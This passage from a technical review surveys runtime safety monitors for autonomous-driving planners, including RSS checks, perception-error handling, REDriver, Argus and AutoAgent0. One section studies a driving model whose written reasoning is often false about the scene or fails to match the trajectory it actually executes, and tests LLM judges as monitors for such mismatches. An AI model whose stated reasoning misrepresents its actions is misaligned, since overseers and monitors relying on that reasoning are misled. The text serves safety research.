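If the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s² and the measured gap stays 7 m too long, the monitor detects a violation after 0.23 s, as it would if the gap really were 45 m. With a response time of 0.5 s, the ego vehicle starts to brake at 0.73 s. It needs 64.6 m to stop but has only 63 m, so it hits the car ahead at about 3.6 m/s (13 km/h).

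Errors in measured speed also affect the required distance. If the car ahead is travelling at 18 m/s but the system measures 20 m/s, the system calculates a required distance of 40.4 m instead of the correct 45.1 m. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* describes a design in which one component measures the gap and others derive the required distance from estimates such as friction, so either the measured gap or the required distance can be wrong.

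Jha, Rushby and Shankar (2020), in *Model-Centered Assurance for Autonomous Systems*, conclude that assurance should focus mainly on the system's internal model of its surroundings, because a conventional monitor can usually keep the car's actions safe if that model is right. The model does not have to be exact. Rushby (2021), in *Model-Centered Assurance*, requires that behaviour that looks safe in the model be safe in the world, but not the reverse. If the true gap is 38 m, a measured gap of 36 m would meet this standard, but one of 45 m would not.

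### The planner's own detections

The easiest source of facts to use is the planner's own list of road users, lanes and occupied space. Checking a plan against this list can reveal contradictions, as in the TransFuser++ example, but not objects that the planner has missed.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) counted such errors for CenterPoint, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data. They examined the area up to 50 m ahead and 5.5 m to either side in 6,019 frames, or recorded moments, from nuScenes. In 918 frames (15 percent), at least one road user had no matching detection within 3 m, so the count includes badly located detections as well as complete misses.

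These errors are hard to notice from the list alone, even though detectors attach a confidence score to each object. Yatbaz and colleagues tried flagging frames whose highest score was low, but this did worse than guessing. They suspect that frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects, which makes a high score somewhere in the frame more likely.

Some errors are visible in the detector's output. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) simulated a rainy night with a parked ambulance causing a partial obstruction. The detection came late, and its confidence rose and then fell again. A monitor cannot recover the time lost to a late detection, but it can guard against flickering detections by keeping a vanished object in its own list for a second or two, unless the sensors clearly show that the space is empty.

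### A second perception system and a map

A separate perception system can detect objects that the planner misses, provided the two do not fail for the same reason. When they disagree, the monitor can, under Rushby's standard, use the shorter of the two measured gaps and include every object that either system reports, without determining which system is right. If the second system measured a gap of 38 m in the example, the monitor would reject the plan. This approach produces more false alarms, as do brakes that any single sensor can trigger.

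With only one perception system, the monitor can still check whether successive measurements are consistent. Jha and colleagues use the model to predict the next sensor readings and treat a large difference as a surprise. If the gap is 45 m and both cars travel at the same speed, the next measurement, a tenth of a second later, should also be about 45 m. A reading of 52 m would mean that the other car had pulled away at 70 m/s, so it must be an error. Other surprises are real events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, and the system must not discard them. The check also can't detect a measurement that is always 7 m too long, because it matches every prediction, so finding that error requires an independent measurement.

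A map supplies facts that the plan and the list of road users lack. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives the example of a plan to move left around a rubbish bin on a road that bends right. The plan ends 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading, so a program given only the waypoints could flag the car as moving the wrong way. Relative to the lane, the car correctly moves left, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it.

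A map can give the monitor the wrong lane position relative to the car if roadworks have moved a lane or the car's estimate of its own position is wrong. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.8 m on either side. If the position estimate is off by 1 m sideways, a plan that crosses the line can appear centred. Both faults may show up as a mismatch between the map and the lane markings that the cameras detect, or as a whole stream of traffic that appears to be driving outside the mapped lanes.

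### The planner's written reasoning

Vision-language-action models such as Alpamayo also describe the scene in words. A sentence like "slow down for the red traffic light" contains a fact about the scene and an intention, and a monitor could in principle use both. VLADriveBench, a benchmark that Yu and colleagues cite, found that Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasoning influences its actions, but that the reasoning of another model, ORION, does not.

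To test how far a monitor could rely on this text, they ran Alpamayo 1.5 in a simulator on scenes reconstructed from real drives and collected 150 pairs of reasoning and trajectory. Annotators first judged the reasoning without looking at the trajectory. They counted it as reliable if its claims about the scene matched the camera images, the manoeuvre was safe and the stated reasons supported the manoeuvre.

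The reasoning was unreliable in a third of cases (50 of 150). In 43 of these, it contained a false or unsupported claim about the scene, for example that the car should keep its distance from a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. The reasoning was reliable in 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes and 3 of 8 cases of giving way. It is therefore weakest as a source of facts in the situations where a monitor most needs facts about gaps and neighbouring lanes.

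The annotators then compared the 100 reliable pieces of reasoning with their trajectories. In 26 cases, the trajectory did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of these 26 (27 percent) were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that matched (3 percent). The percentages are rough because only nine trajectories were unsafe, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

A mismatch is thus a warning sign even for a monitor that has no other information about the scene. Yu and colleagues built three monitors to detect it:

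- The rule-based monitor converts the text and the trajectory into standard labels, using a dictionary of 200 phrases, and checks that they match.
- The waypoint monitor gives both to an AI model, the judge, which scores the match from 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.
- The lane-aware monitor also gives the judge the car's position relative to its lane, taken from a detailed map.

The table shows how well they performed on the 100 pairs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of mismatches found). The next two columns count alarms on unsafe and safe trajectories, whether or not those trajectories matched the text.

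| Monitor | Judge | F1 for mismatches | Unsafe trajectories flagged (of 9) | Safe trajectories flagged (of 91) | Median delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | None | 0.38 | 2 | 20 | 0.002 s |
| Waypoint | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58 | 6 | 44 | 27.2 s |
| Waypoint | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.62 | 5 | 30 | 2.9 s |
| Waypoint | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.61 | 5 | 28 | Not measured |
| Waypoint | Jev 1.14 | 0.56 | 6 | 43 | 0.09 s |
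| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.71 | 7 | 32 | 30.5 s |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.78 | 7 | 21 | 3.75 s |
| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.82 | 7 | 18 | Not measured |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 0.65 | 7 | 38 | 0.10 s |

Lane data helped every judge, mainly because the judges stopped mistaking bends for sideways manoeuvres. Response time is a bigger obstacle. Alpamayo produces a plan every tenth of a second, and only the rule-based monitor and Jev, which returns probabilities instead of text, come close to keeping up. Jev, however, has the lowest F1 of the lane-aware versions. DeepSeek's median response time is 3.75 s, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 75 m.

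Consecutive plans overlap, so a monitor may not need to check every one. It could also wait for two alarms in a row. In a test with Qwen on 92 of the pairs, waiting for the second alarm raised precision from 0.58 to 0.88 but lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.60.

Some of the remaining errors occurred because the judges received no data about other road users and had to infer from the ego vehicle's speed whether it was keeping its distance. An RSS check would determine this with one measurement. Other errors occurred because the judges interpreted the text too literally. For example, Qwen rejected a "stop" because the car was still creeping at a few centimetres per second.

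A monitor of this kind also cannot flag an unsafe trajectory that matches the planner's reasoning, except by mistake. The F1 scores exclude 50 pairs with unreliable reasoning, which people removed by hand and which contained 8 of the 17 unsafe trajectories in the whole set. Nobody would remove such pairs in a moving car, and Yu and colleagues say that automatic screening of the reasoning is still needed.

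They list further caveats. One annotator labelled most of the pairs, and a second independently checked only ten. They chose the scenes for variety, so the percentages do not describe ordinary traffic. They tested one model, which already has a successor, in one simulator, and no alarm changed how the car drove. For comparison, a rule that nothing may be within the area the car could reach in 2 s flagged 4 of the 9 unsafe trajectories and 33 of the 91 safe ones. The researchers call this rule a simple reference point, and a well-built symbolic monitor with good facts might do much better.

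### Detecting unfamiliar input

All four sources can be wrong without producing a contradiction that would reveal the error. Neural networks tend to fail on inputs unlike their training data, so one response is to have a second program detect such inputs and warn the monitor that its facts may be unreliable.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes monitors that check the values of neurons inside the network. In the simplest version, an engineer runs all the training data through the network and records the smallest and largest value of each neuron in a layer near the output. If a neuron ranged from 0.2 to 3.1 in training and reaches 3.4 on the road, the monitor raises a warning. Another version records only whether each neuron is above or below a threshold and warns when the combination did not occur in training.

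Both versions raise false alarms over small changes, such as a slight change in the light. Cheng therefore uses bound propagation, the method for calculating a network's output range, to work out how far small changes to each training input could move the neuron values, and widens the recorded ranges to match. A warning then proves that no training input was close to the current one, by the engineer's definition of "close". The absence of a warning doesn't prove that the network has read the scene correctly, because it can also misread a scene that looks familiar.

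In a test on a laboratory race track, the wider ranges reduced false alarms from 0.62 to 0.125 percent. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. At ten images a second, 0.125 percent means a false alarm every 80 seconds on average, which is far too often for emergency braking. Some other versions raised no false alarms but also hardly any correct ones.

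Yatbaz and colleagues address the more useful question of whether the detector has missed something. Their monitor, TRIM, passes a summary of CenterPoint's internal values over four frames to a small network trained to recognise misses. Its AUROC is 0.704, compared with 0.686 when it uses a single frame and 0.5 for guessing. AUROC is the probability that the monitor gives a higher score to a random frame with a miss than to a random frame without one.

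To catch 95 percent of the frames with a miss, TRIM has to raise a false alarm on 76 percent of the frames without one. In the test set, that is about 870 correct alarms and 3,870 false ones. Only 18 percent of the alarms are correct, barely more than the 15 percent expected from random alarms. The researchers reasonably present TRIM as a lightweight additional signal, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

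Weak results are common in this field. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) found that two standard types of learned monitor improved safety no more than random alarms and raised so many alarms that the driver would often have had to take over. The paper's own monitor uses readable fuzzy rules, in which a condition can be partly true, and interfered much less with normal driving. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats detecting unfamiliar input as only one part of monitoring.

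### Testing the plan against a scene with a missed car

Most perception errors do not endanger the car. Missing a vehicle parked on a side street does not affect a plan to drive straight on, so braking in response would be unnecessary. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) therefore builds a plausible alternative scene that corrects the suspected error, and compares the plan's risk there with its risk in the scene as perceived. If the risk hardly changes, the car can continue.

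Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues (2024) report in *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* that this approach was too slow to run in a moving car. Their system, SPARQ, trains a neural network to predict the result of the comparison. They removed a car from each of many recorded Las Vegas traffic scenes and generated plans for what remained. They then put the car back and scored the plans with seven ranked rules in signal temporal logic, from avoiding collisions down to staying aligned with the route. SPARQ learned to predict whether a plan would be rated safe, risky or critical.

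They compared SPARQ with methods based on reachable sets. The results for critical plans were:

| Method | Critical plans found | Alarms that were correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SPARQ | 92% | 72% |
| Reachable set, missed car may change speed | 99% | 30% |
| Reachable set, missed car holds its speed | 92% | 35% |
| Both cars steer towards a collision | 94% | 23% |

SPARQ raises far fewer false alarms but misses 8 percent of the critical plans, compared with 1 percent for the most cautious method. The test also favours SPARQ somewhat, because the scoring assumes that other vehicles keep to their lanes. A plan that is dangerous only if the missed car swerves therefore counts as safe, and an alarm on it counts as false.

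SPARQ evaluates about 256 plans in 0.024 s. The explicit rules take about 0.05 s to do the same, which would still be fast enough to run ten times a second. A developer who wants verdicts that an assessor can read could therefore keep the rules and accept the extra delay.

Finding the missed car is the harder problem. SPARQ needs a separate perception monitor to report roughly where the car is and how fast it is moving. In the tests, Chakraborty and colleagues supplied this information from the recordings. TRIM could not supply it because it flags a frame without locating the miss. A second perception system could, but only for cars it detects.

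A monitor without such a report could place an imaginary car at many positions and check the plan against each one. In SPARQ's predictions, an undetected car makes the plan critical at almost any position close to the ego vehicle but makes no difference at the edge of the map. If the monitor had to assume an undetected car right in front, it would reject every plan, so it needs some evidence of where a car could plausibly have been missed.

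### Carrying error bounds into the rule

Errors in the measured position or speed of a detected car are easier to handle, because engineers can measure how large they get. If a speed measurement $\hat v$ is wrong by at most $\Delta_v$, the rule can use $\hat v + \Delta_v$ as the ego vehicle's speed. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves that a robot using this substitution stays safe. However, the robot can no longer tell from the measurement alone whether it has stopped.

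In the car-following rule, the cautious choice is the shortest possible gap, the highest possible speed for the ego vehicle and the lowest for the car ahead. Each allowance increases the smallest measured gap that passes:

| Errors the rule allows for | Smallest measured gap that passes |
| --- | --- |
| None | 40.4 m |
| Gap wrong by up to 2 m | 42.4 m |
| Also the other car's speed, by up to 1 m/s | 44.8 m |
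| Also the ego vehicle's speed, by up to 0.2 m/s | 46.0 m |
| Only the gap, by up to 7 m | 47.4 m |

With the first three allowances combined, the monitor rejects the 45 m plan even when every measurement is exact. If every car kept a distance of 46 m, a lane would carry about 1,400 cars an hour instead of 1,600. Better sensors can recover some of this lost capacity. Allowing for a 7 m error would have prevented the mistake in the 38 m example, but someone would have had to know in advance that errors of that size occur.

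Most sensors have no strict maximum error, so engineers usually work with a bound that holds with a certain probability. *Safe Hierarchical Navigation in Crowded Dynamic Uncertain Environments* (2023) adds such a bound to a robot's safe distance and increases the bound for later moments, because errors in estimated speed add up over time. The probability needs to be chosen carefully because the monitor checks so often. If a measurement exceeds its bound once in 1,000 checks and the monitor checks ten times a second, this happens about every 100 seconds, although usually no other car is close enough for it to matter.

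*Perceive With Confidence* (Dixit, Mei and colleagues, 2024) derives a bound from test data with a method called conformal prediction. In a simple version applied to the gap, engineers would record 99 drives and note the largest overestimate of the gap in each. They would then sort these values and use the 95th smallest as the allowance. On a new drive under the same conditions, the overestimate would stay within the allowance with a probability of at least 95 percent.

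Their own experiment used a four-legged robot walking among chairs. The bound sets how much to enlarge each detected box so that the boxes together cover all the real furniture. They calculate it from the worst error over all sampled positions in a room, because enlarging the boxes changes the robot's route and therefore what it sees. A version that averaged over positions missed more obstacles than intended at every setting they tested. Their method made navigation up to 40 percent safer than the alternatives, but the robot completed modestly fewer tasks.

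The robot regains some space by keeping only the overlap between successive boxes, which works because chairs stay where they are. Since cars move, a driving system would need a different way to shrink the boxes. For an error rate of 1 drive in 10,000, the simple version of the guarantee also requires at least 9,999 recorded drives, all representative of the conditions the car will meet.

Koopman and colleagues object to putting probabilities into RSS at all. They argue that calling something a worst case when it holds only with some probability hides the problem, and that using distributions in the formula loses much of the value of a proof. They propose dividing the driving conditions into micro-ODDs instead. This suits friction and slopes better than faulty distance measurements, which can occur in any micro-ODD.

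*Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) has the developer set an explicit limit on the acceptable risk that the true RSS distance is larger than the one the car applies. The method then calculates the applied distance from that limit. In a simulated motorway merge, changing the limit traded safety against performance. An assessor can at least see the limit and dispute it, which is not possible when an engineer has rounded a sensor's error up to a convenient number.

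The classification of an object can also be uncertain. Czarnecki's *Uncertainty-Centric Assurance of ML-Based Perception* presents PURSS, an extension of RSS that handles wrong or imprecise classifications as well as measurement errors. If an object could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, a conservative monitor accepts only plans that are safe in both cases. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), PURSS treats a misperception as potentially dangerous if it leads the system to permit an action that correct perception would rule out. For example, mistaking a cyclist for a signpost could lead the monitor to accept a plan that leaves no room for a swerve, while confusing a van with a lorry may not affect which plans it accepts.

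Some planners adjust the margin during the drive. *Multi-Uncertainty Aware Autonomous Cooperative Planning* (2024) increases the distance to another vehicle when the detector's confidence in that vehicle is low. This is sensible for a car that is hard to see in rain, but it does nothing for a cyclist the detector has missed, because the planner has no confidence score or measured distance for that cyclist.

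## Deciding what the car does when a plan is rejected

Rejecting a plan only helps if the car has something safer to do instead. The monitor or the software around it can respond in several ways:

| Response | When it fits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take the planner's next-best proposal | The planner proposes several plans and another one passes | All the proposals may contain the same mistake |
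| Repair the plan | The plan narrowly breaks a rule | The repaired plan may be impossible to drive or may break another rule |
| Brake in the lane | Time is short, or the car knows little about its surroundings | The car becomes an obstacle |
| Pull over | The car can still see and steer, and there is free space beside the lane | It takes longer and may cross other road users' paths |
| Hand over to another controller | The planner is stuck or keeps producing bad plans | The other controller can make mistakes too |
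| Hand over to a person | The car can wait safely for an answer | People respond slowly and can be wrong |

There isn't time for some of these options. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary lorry 60 m ahead. As in the Simplex example, it needs 37 m to stop, so it has to brake within 23 m, which it covers in a little over a second. A program can check dozens of alternative plans in that time, but a human driver may react too late.

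If the lorry is only 30 m ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car cannot avoid the collision, but braking can reduce the speed at impact to about 9 m/s. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) asks designers to define and document the boundary, in terms of distance and speed, between situations where the car should still prevent harm and those where it can only limit it. An assessor can then see which applies.

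In a reasonable design, the car tries the quick alternatives while there is time and brakes when time runs out. A car that computes a fail-safe manoeuvre before it accepts each plan always has that last option ready.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A car that cannot safely continue should reach what the SAE standard J3016 calls a minimal risk condition. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists the usual ways to get there: slowing down, pulling over to the kerb, stopping and switching on the hazard lights. The concept is based on the assumption that reducing the car's motion reduces the risk.

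This assumption is weakest on a motorway, where traffic approaches a stopped car fastest. A driver who reacts in 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 37 m to stop from 50 km/h, but about 143 m from 120 km/h. If a car stops in its lane just beyond a bend, a driver who first sees it from 100 m away can stop in time at 50 km/h but not at 120 km/h.

*Automated vehicles* (2026) considers the hard shoulder the least risky place to stop in most cases and a motorway lane usually unsafe. If stopping in the lane is still the best option, the car should afterwards try to rejoin the traffic or reach the shoulder. Leaving the lane does not have to take much longer than braking in it. In *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023), the sideways movement took less time than the braking, and the vehicles behind closed the gap in traffic sooner when the faulty car left the lane.

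But a car can pull over only if it can still perceive its surroundings. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings should not be called a "minimal risk manoeuvre", even if it ends well. By this standard, an emergency stop that uses no knowledge of the scene is only a last resort.

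A rejected plan usually leaves the car in a better position than a hardware fault does, because the brakes, steering and sensors still work and the planner may produce a good plan a moment later. The car therefore often has better options than stopping. If it does stop, it needs a way to set off again. A remote assistant can help, but assistants also make mistakes, as in the school-bus incident in Austin, so the monitor should check the plan again after a person intervenes.

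### Repairing a plan with REDriver

If a plan is only slightly wrong, a small correction may be enough. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) adds such a correction to Apollo, Baidu's open-source modular driving system. It sits between the planner and the low-level controller, and uses the STL margin, which measures how far a plan is from breaking a rule, to decide which part of the plan to change.

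Their worked example is a car that approaches a traffic light. A simplified version of the rule requires a car that is going straight on, and is within 2 m of the stop line while the signal is red, to slow to below 0.5 m/s within 3 s. The third column of the table gives the distance to the line, and the last gives the rule's margin for the plan up to that time:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance to line (m) | Predicted signal | Margin |
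| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7.01 | 44.00 | Green | 42.00 |
| 2 | 6.13 | 30.66 | Yellow | 28.66 |
| 4 | 5.44 | 19.17 | Yellow | 17.17 |
| 6 | 5.09 | 8.15 | Yellow | 6.15 |
| 8 | 3.89 | −0.75 | Red | 0 |

The plan takes the car over the line on red. REDriver repairs it as follows:

1. It finds the first moment at which the margin falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10, this is at 6 s.
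2. It calculates the gradient of the margin for each quantity at that moment, which is how much the margin changes when the quantity changes slightly. The distances to the stop line and to the junction each have a gradient of 0.5. The gradient for speed is less than one ten-millionth.
3. It selects the quantity with the largest gradient among those the car can control, which excludes the colour of the signal.
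4. It divides the missing margin by the gradient to get the size of the change: (10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7 m. If a change would lower the margin, REDriver halves it until it no longer does.
5. It moves the car's planned position at 6 s back by 7.7 m and sends the plan to the controller.

Calculating the gradient takes some care because "always" uses the smallest margin over time, and a minimum switches abruptly from one value to another. REDriver replaces it with a smooth approximation:

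$$\widetilde{\min}(x_1,\dots,x_m) = -\frac{1}{a}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{m} e^{-a x_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\widetilde{\min}}{\partial x_k} = \frac{e^{-a x_k}}{\sum_i e^{-a x_i}}$$

with $a = 10$. The gradient gives each value a share of the responsibility, and the smallest value gets the largest share. For a rule that the speed must always exceed 5 m/s, the first four speeds in the table have margins of 2.01, 1.13, 0.44 and 0.09 m/s. The last one has a gradient of 0.97, so REDriver would change the speed at 6 s. In the traffic-light example, the stop line and the junction are equally far away and get half each. Moving the car back increases both distances at once, which is why the margin rises to 13.85 instead of the intended 10.

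The repaired plan is still not good. REDriver changes only the position at 6 s, so the car would average 1.7 m/s over the 2 s before that point and 8.3 m/s over the 2 s after it, and would still cross the line on red. Sun and colleagues accept such inconsistencies because they treat the planner as a black box and do not model how position and speed depend on each other. The method relies on repetition, with REDriver checking each new plan the planner produces and correcting an earlier part of the plan as the car approaches the line. A monitor should recheck every repaired plan for feasibility and distance.

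Sun and colleagues tested REDriver on simulated scenes in which Apollo usually breaks Chinese traffic law. It enforced seven of 14 listed rules, by their standard of complying in more than half of the runs. The simulator could not test the other seven, for example because the simulated car had no fog lights. At three junctions, they ran Apollo 7.0 100 times for each setting:

| Setting | Double-lined junction | Single-direction junction | T-junction |
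| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo alone | 40 | 18 | 45 |
| Threshold 0 | 73 | 26 | 41 |
| Threshold 0.6 | 98 | 91 | 55 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 99 | 96 | 42 |
| Threshold 1.0 | 80 | 35 | 43 |

The numbers are runs that complied with the traffic-light rules. With a threshold of zero, REDriver often reacts too late. Compliance drops sharply at 1.0 because many lawful plans have a margin of exactly 1, so REDriver starts to repair them too. At the single-direction junction, the share of plans it changed rose from 3.6 to 42.6 percent. Compliance improved little at the T-junction because it was busy, and Apollo's own stop command overrides the repaired plan.

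REDriver takes under 2.5 ms per plan on average and under 12 ms at most, which is fast enough for almost any situation. But the results show better compliance with traffic law, which does not necessarily mean fewer crashes. At two of the junctions, Apollo broke the law by hesitating at a green light, and REDriver made it drive on. REDriver assumes its sensor data is accurate, so a repair that moves the car forward could be dangerous if Apollo had stopped for something missing from that data.

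### Handing over to a simpler driver: Argus

REDriver works only if the plan is worth repairing. In *Argus*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) present a system that instead takes full control from the planner until the danger has passed. They tested it with three end-to-end planners, UniAD, TCP and VAD.

For each plan, Argus predicts the motion of the ego vehicle and other vehicles over the next 3 s, holding each vehicle's current acceleration and steering constant. It enlarges the predicted outlines over time to allow for errors. It then checks for three hazards: a collision, a missed stop signal and a car that has stalled for no good reason. A predicted collision counts only if the time remaining before it does not increase from one check to the next, which filters out cases where the planner is already avoiding it.

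Argus takes over only after more than one warning. It keeps the last five results for collisions and for stop signals, and the best setting in the tests used a threshold of four warnings. It returns control to the planner only after 20 consecutive checks without a hazard. Like the separate thresholds in a Simplex design, this prevents rapid switching back and forth.

The fallback finds a path around stationary obstacles on a grid with 1 m cells and sets the speed with the intelligent driver model (IDM), a standard formula for following another car:

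$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the ego vehicle's speed, $v_0$ its desired speed, $s$ the gap, $s^*$ the desired gap and $\Delta v$ the closing speed. The constants are the minimum gap $s_0$, the time gap $T$, the maximum acceleration $a$ and the comfortable braking $b$. Argus applies the formula to the car in front and to every other road user the ego vehicle might hit, then uses the lowest speed it gives. It treats a red light or stop sign as a stationary obstacle on the lane, so the same formula stops the car there.

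The results on Bench2Drive were:

| Planner | Routes completed successfully: alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect scene data | Collisions per km: alone | With Argus | With Argus and perfect scene data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCP | 14.6% | 32.7% | 38.6% | 8.2 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| UniAD | 14.1% | 39.6% | 52.3% | 10.7 | 4.9 | 3.9 |
| VAD | 17.3% | 39.1% | 44.6% | 10.7 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

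Argus more than doubled the success rates and roughly halved the collisions. The published average improvement of 150 percent in driving score is less informative, because it averages a 54 percent gain on these routes with a 247 percent gain on 20 much longer routes, where the scores started near zero. On the longer routes, UniAD's score rose from 0.50 to 2.11 out of 100, and no planner completed any route with or without Argus.

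Wang and colleagues claim a formal safety guarantee that holds if perception and the vehicle model are accurate. But even with perfect scene data, UniAD and Argus together had 3.9 collisions per km, so the guarantee does not cover everything that happens in the simulator.

The fallback's settings are also a problem for a real car. Its comfortable braking is set to 20 m/s², but the dry road in the earlier tyre example allows only 7.8 m/s². Its minimum gap of 4 m and time gap of 0.25 s give a desired gap of 9 m behind a car at 20 m/s. RSS required 40.4 m in the car-following scene, so a monitor that applied RSS to the fallback would reject it.

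The hazard check takes 365 ms, nearly all of it spent building a picture of the scene from the camera images, and the fallback adds 12 ms. UniAD takes about 535 ms per plan on the same computers, so four warnings take at least 1.6 s to accumulate, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 32 m. Waiting for several warnings reduces false alarms, but about 36 percent of the takeovers were still unnecessary by Wang and colleagues' definition, and Argus missed about 6 percent of the violations.

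Apollo completed 12.7 percent of the Bench2Drive routes alone, 30.5 percent with REDriver and 36.8 percent with Argus. Argus's lead is plausible on routes with many blockages, which are easier to get past with a new path than with a small correction. However, Argus's developers ran the comparison, and REDriver is designed mainly to enforce traffic law.

### Rejecting, stopping and recovering: AutoAgent0

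*AutoAgent0* (2026) separately measures how much is contributed by rejecting plans, seeing the scene better and finding a way out. Its system first looks for an acceptable plan among the planner's own proposals. If none passes, a language model that also receives camera images selects one of 15 recovery manoeuvres, such as waiting, creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle on the left. A program turns the choice into trajectories with different distances and speeds, and the rule-based verifier checks them. If all fail, the language model receives the reasons and can choose again, with at most three calls in total. If nothing passes, the car brakes.

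The verifier scores each plan with a variant of the PDMS formula that replaces comfort with lane keeping and adds a veto for plans that come too close to a pedestrian. A plan needs a score of at least 0.43 to pass. This threshold rejects any plan that fails completely on two of the three averaged criteria (time to collision, progress and lane keeping), but a plan that fails only on time to collision with another vehicle can still score 0.58 and pass.

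The main tests used SparseDriveV2, a planner that scores many candidate trajectories, on the 200 routes of *Fail2Drive*. Each row adds one part to the row above, except that the last row replaces the system's scene information with the simulator's own data:

| System | Successful routes | Driving score | Collisions per route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 66.5 | 0.445 |
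| With rule-based verification | 60.0% | 69.1 | 0.095 |
| With better scene information | 74.0% | 76.0 | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 80.0 | 0.145 |
| Full system, perfect scene information | 90.3% | 81.4 | 0.110 |

Verification alone prevented about 70 of 89 collisions over 200 routes, but slightly fewer routes succeeded than without it. When the verifier rejected a dangerous plan, the car could only brake. Many routes that would have ended in a collision presumably ended with a stationary car, which also counts as a failure.

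AutoAgent0 compares camera and lidar data from a separate detector and can query the language model about objects on which they disagree. The improved scene information prevented collisions with road users that had been missed and unnecessary stops for objects that were not there. Even so, the planner failed to produce an acceptable proposal about 54 times per kilometre. Many proposals therefore provide little protection when they all come from one planner that has misjudged the scene.

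Recovery manoeuvres got the car past many of the blockages and reduced those events to about 20 per kilometre. They also nearly tripled collisions, from about 10 to 29 over 200 routes, because driving around an obstacle is riskier than staying still. Whether this is an improvement depends on how serious the collisions are, which the figures don't show. A cautious developer might allow these manoeuvres only at walking pace.

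With perfect scene information, success rose by another 6.9 percentage points, and *AutoAgent0* identifies perception as the main remaining limit. That is right for completing routes, but the collision rate fell only from 0.145 to 0.110, so most of the collisions probably have other causes.

### Choosing a recovery manoeuvre

Giving the system more manoeuvres did not help by itself. When it chose among them at random, 73.0 percent of routes succeeded, with 0.210 collisions per route, both worse than with braking alone. Letting the language model choose raised success to 77.0 percent. Searching for good distances and speeds, and repeating the request without new information, added almost nothing. Most of the remaining gain came from telling the model why the verifier had rejected its previous choice.

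In one scene, the three models responded differently to a vehicle blocking the road. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest, misjudged the vehicle's motion and the free space, switched between creeping and swerving, and ended with a collision and a timeout. Opus 5 reversed after failed attempts, which made room to pass on the right. GPT-6 Astra also misjudged the motion at first, but it braked and waited, which gave it time to correct its mistake and drive past. Over all the routes, Qwen had 0.210 collisions per route, Opus 0.145 and Astra 0.125.

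The verifier's threshold involves the same trade-off. In a test on 34 routes, raising the threshold from 0.43 to 0.60 meant that every plan had to pass the time-to-collision check. Collisions fell from two to one, but the number of routes that timed out rose from two to eight. At 0.84 there were no collisions and 12 timeouts. The test is too small to establish the best threshold, but it shows how easily a strict monitor can keep the car from moving.

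AutoAgent0 also improved other planners. It raised UniAD's success rate from 32.0 to 69.0 percent and that of a stronger planner, BridgeDrive, from 85.0 to 90.3 percent. Part of UniAD's gain may come from the added detector's lidar, since UniAD uses only cameras. For BridgeDrive, the added detector was adapted from the planner's own, so the detector and planner were less independent. The researchers had also trained parts of the detector on data from the simulator used in these tests and did not measure how much this contributed.

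On NavSafe-∞, a more photorealistic benchmark with 280 scenarios, SparseDriveV2's success rate rose from 48.8 to 63.6 percent. Its comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0 because the manoeuvres are less smooth than normal driving.

### The delay from a language model

In these tests, the simulator paused while the language model computed its answer. The median delay, measured separately on 20 saved situations, was 4.7 s for Opus 5, 4.4 s for GPT-6 Astra and 8.9 s for Qwen, which ran on a local computer. A real car at 20 m/s would travel 94 m while waiting for Opus 5. The paper states that its safety gains do not demonstrate protection during such a delay.

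A real car would have to brake or follow a stored fail-safe manoeuvre while it waits for the language model's answer. This would probably preserve much of the benefit at a blocked road, where the car can stand still for five seconds and then drive around the obstacle. The answer would not help when a pedestrian steps out, because the car would have stopped or hit the person before it arrived. The ordinary checks are much faster, with a median of 79 ms for a whole set of proposals, and do not need a new answer from the language model each time.

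### What the comparison shows about RSS

The researchers also compared AutoAgent0 with other additions to SparseDriveV2, including AESOP, an earlier method that consults a language model when a scene looks unusual. They reserved 40 routes for calibration and ran each system once on the other 160, half of them familiar and half unfamiliar.

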